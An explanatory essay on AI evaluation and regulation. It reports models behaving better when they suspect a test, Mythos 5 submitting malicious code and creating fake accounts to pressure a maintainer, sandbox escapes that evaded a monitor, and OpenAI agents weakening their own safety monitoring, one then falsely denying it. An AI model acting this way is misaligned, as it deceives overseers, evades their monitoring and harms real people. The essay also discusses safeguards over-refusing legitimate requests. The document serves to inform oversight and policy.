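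Greater access didn't make all the evidence public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a fair concern. Auditors could address this concern by showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence. Without some arrangement like this, outsiders have to trust the auditor almost as much as they would have to trust the company if there were no audit.

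### When a model suspects a test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

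A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show that the results were wrong. An invented example shows how they could be. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs and 5% of real tasks, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.4%, while the rate in use is about 9.6%. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use.

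There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempted it to take an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

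cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic checked whether a model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of the company's audits, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results.

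Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

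In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because the model might act differently once it believes the stakes are real.

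Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Evaluators could investigate this by telling the model in a random half of runs that it is being tested, or by using records of real work to build tests that are harder to recognise as tests.

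If tests before release are less trustworthy, monitoring matters more, but monitoring is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

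In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

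### Incidents outside the test

Incidents on real systems avoid part of this problem because they happened regardless of what the model believed. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

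A tighter legal deadline might not have changed that. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects would probably not qualify. Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to qualifying, because the law also covers some deception by a model to subvert its developer's monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. An instruction such as "resolve every complaint" could have a similar effect on the broadband company's agent.

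Like other incident counts, the 19 cases don't show how often such failures happen, and the number depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched. A search can miss cases, as happened at Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff noticed while gathering material for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

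Those four cases and the AISI incident all began as tests, so deeper testing of capable models carries its own risks. Testers need secure isolation and live monitoring before they give a model a realistic target, which adds to the cost. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Companies help supply those facts when they publish incidents.

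### What capability triggers catch and miss

Supporters of capability triggers point to dangers that no sector regulator is responsible for. For example, a model that can help a novice attack a water company's computers isn't a medical device or a bank model, and its developer never intended that use. Testing the model once, before release, is also cheaper than asking every deployer to look for abilities it has no reason to want.

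Critics reply that nearly all uses of a capable model may be harmless. A developer has to pay to test whether the model could help someone build weapons, even if most customers want help with spreadsheets, and strict safeguards may refuse a biology student's legitimate question. The cost of testing seems tolerable while it falls on a few very large companies that can spread it over many customers. Refusals burden users, so developers should measure how many harmless requests their safeguards block as well as how many dangerous ones.

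The more serious objection is that capability triggers miss harmful systems that aren't very capable. Tests for hacking or bioweapons capabilities would have found nothing in the algorithm that put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones, and it would have fallen far below a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability criteria poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which a model's performance alone doesn't reveal. They also warn that companies may game whatever threshold or category decides their duties, for instance by keeping a model just below the limit.

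Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the danger of the health algorithm came from how the hospital used it. Such systems need a testing trigger based on their use, and the broadband company's agent needs one based on the actions it can take. If the company let the same agent disconnect customers for unpaid bills, it should test the agent again, even though the model's capabilities hadn't changed.
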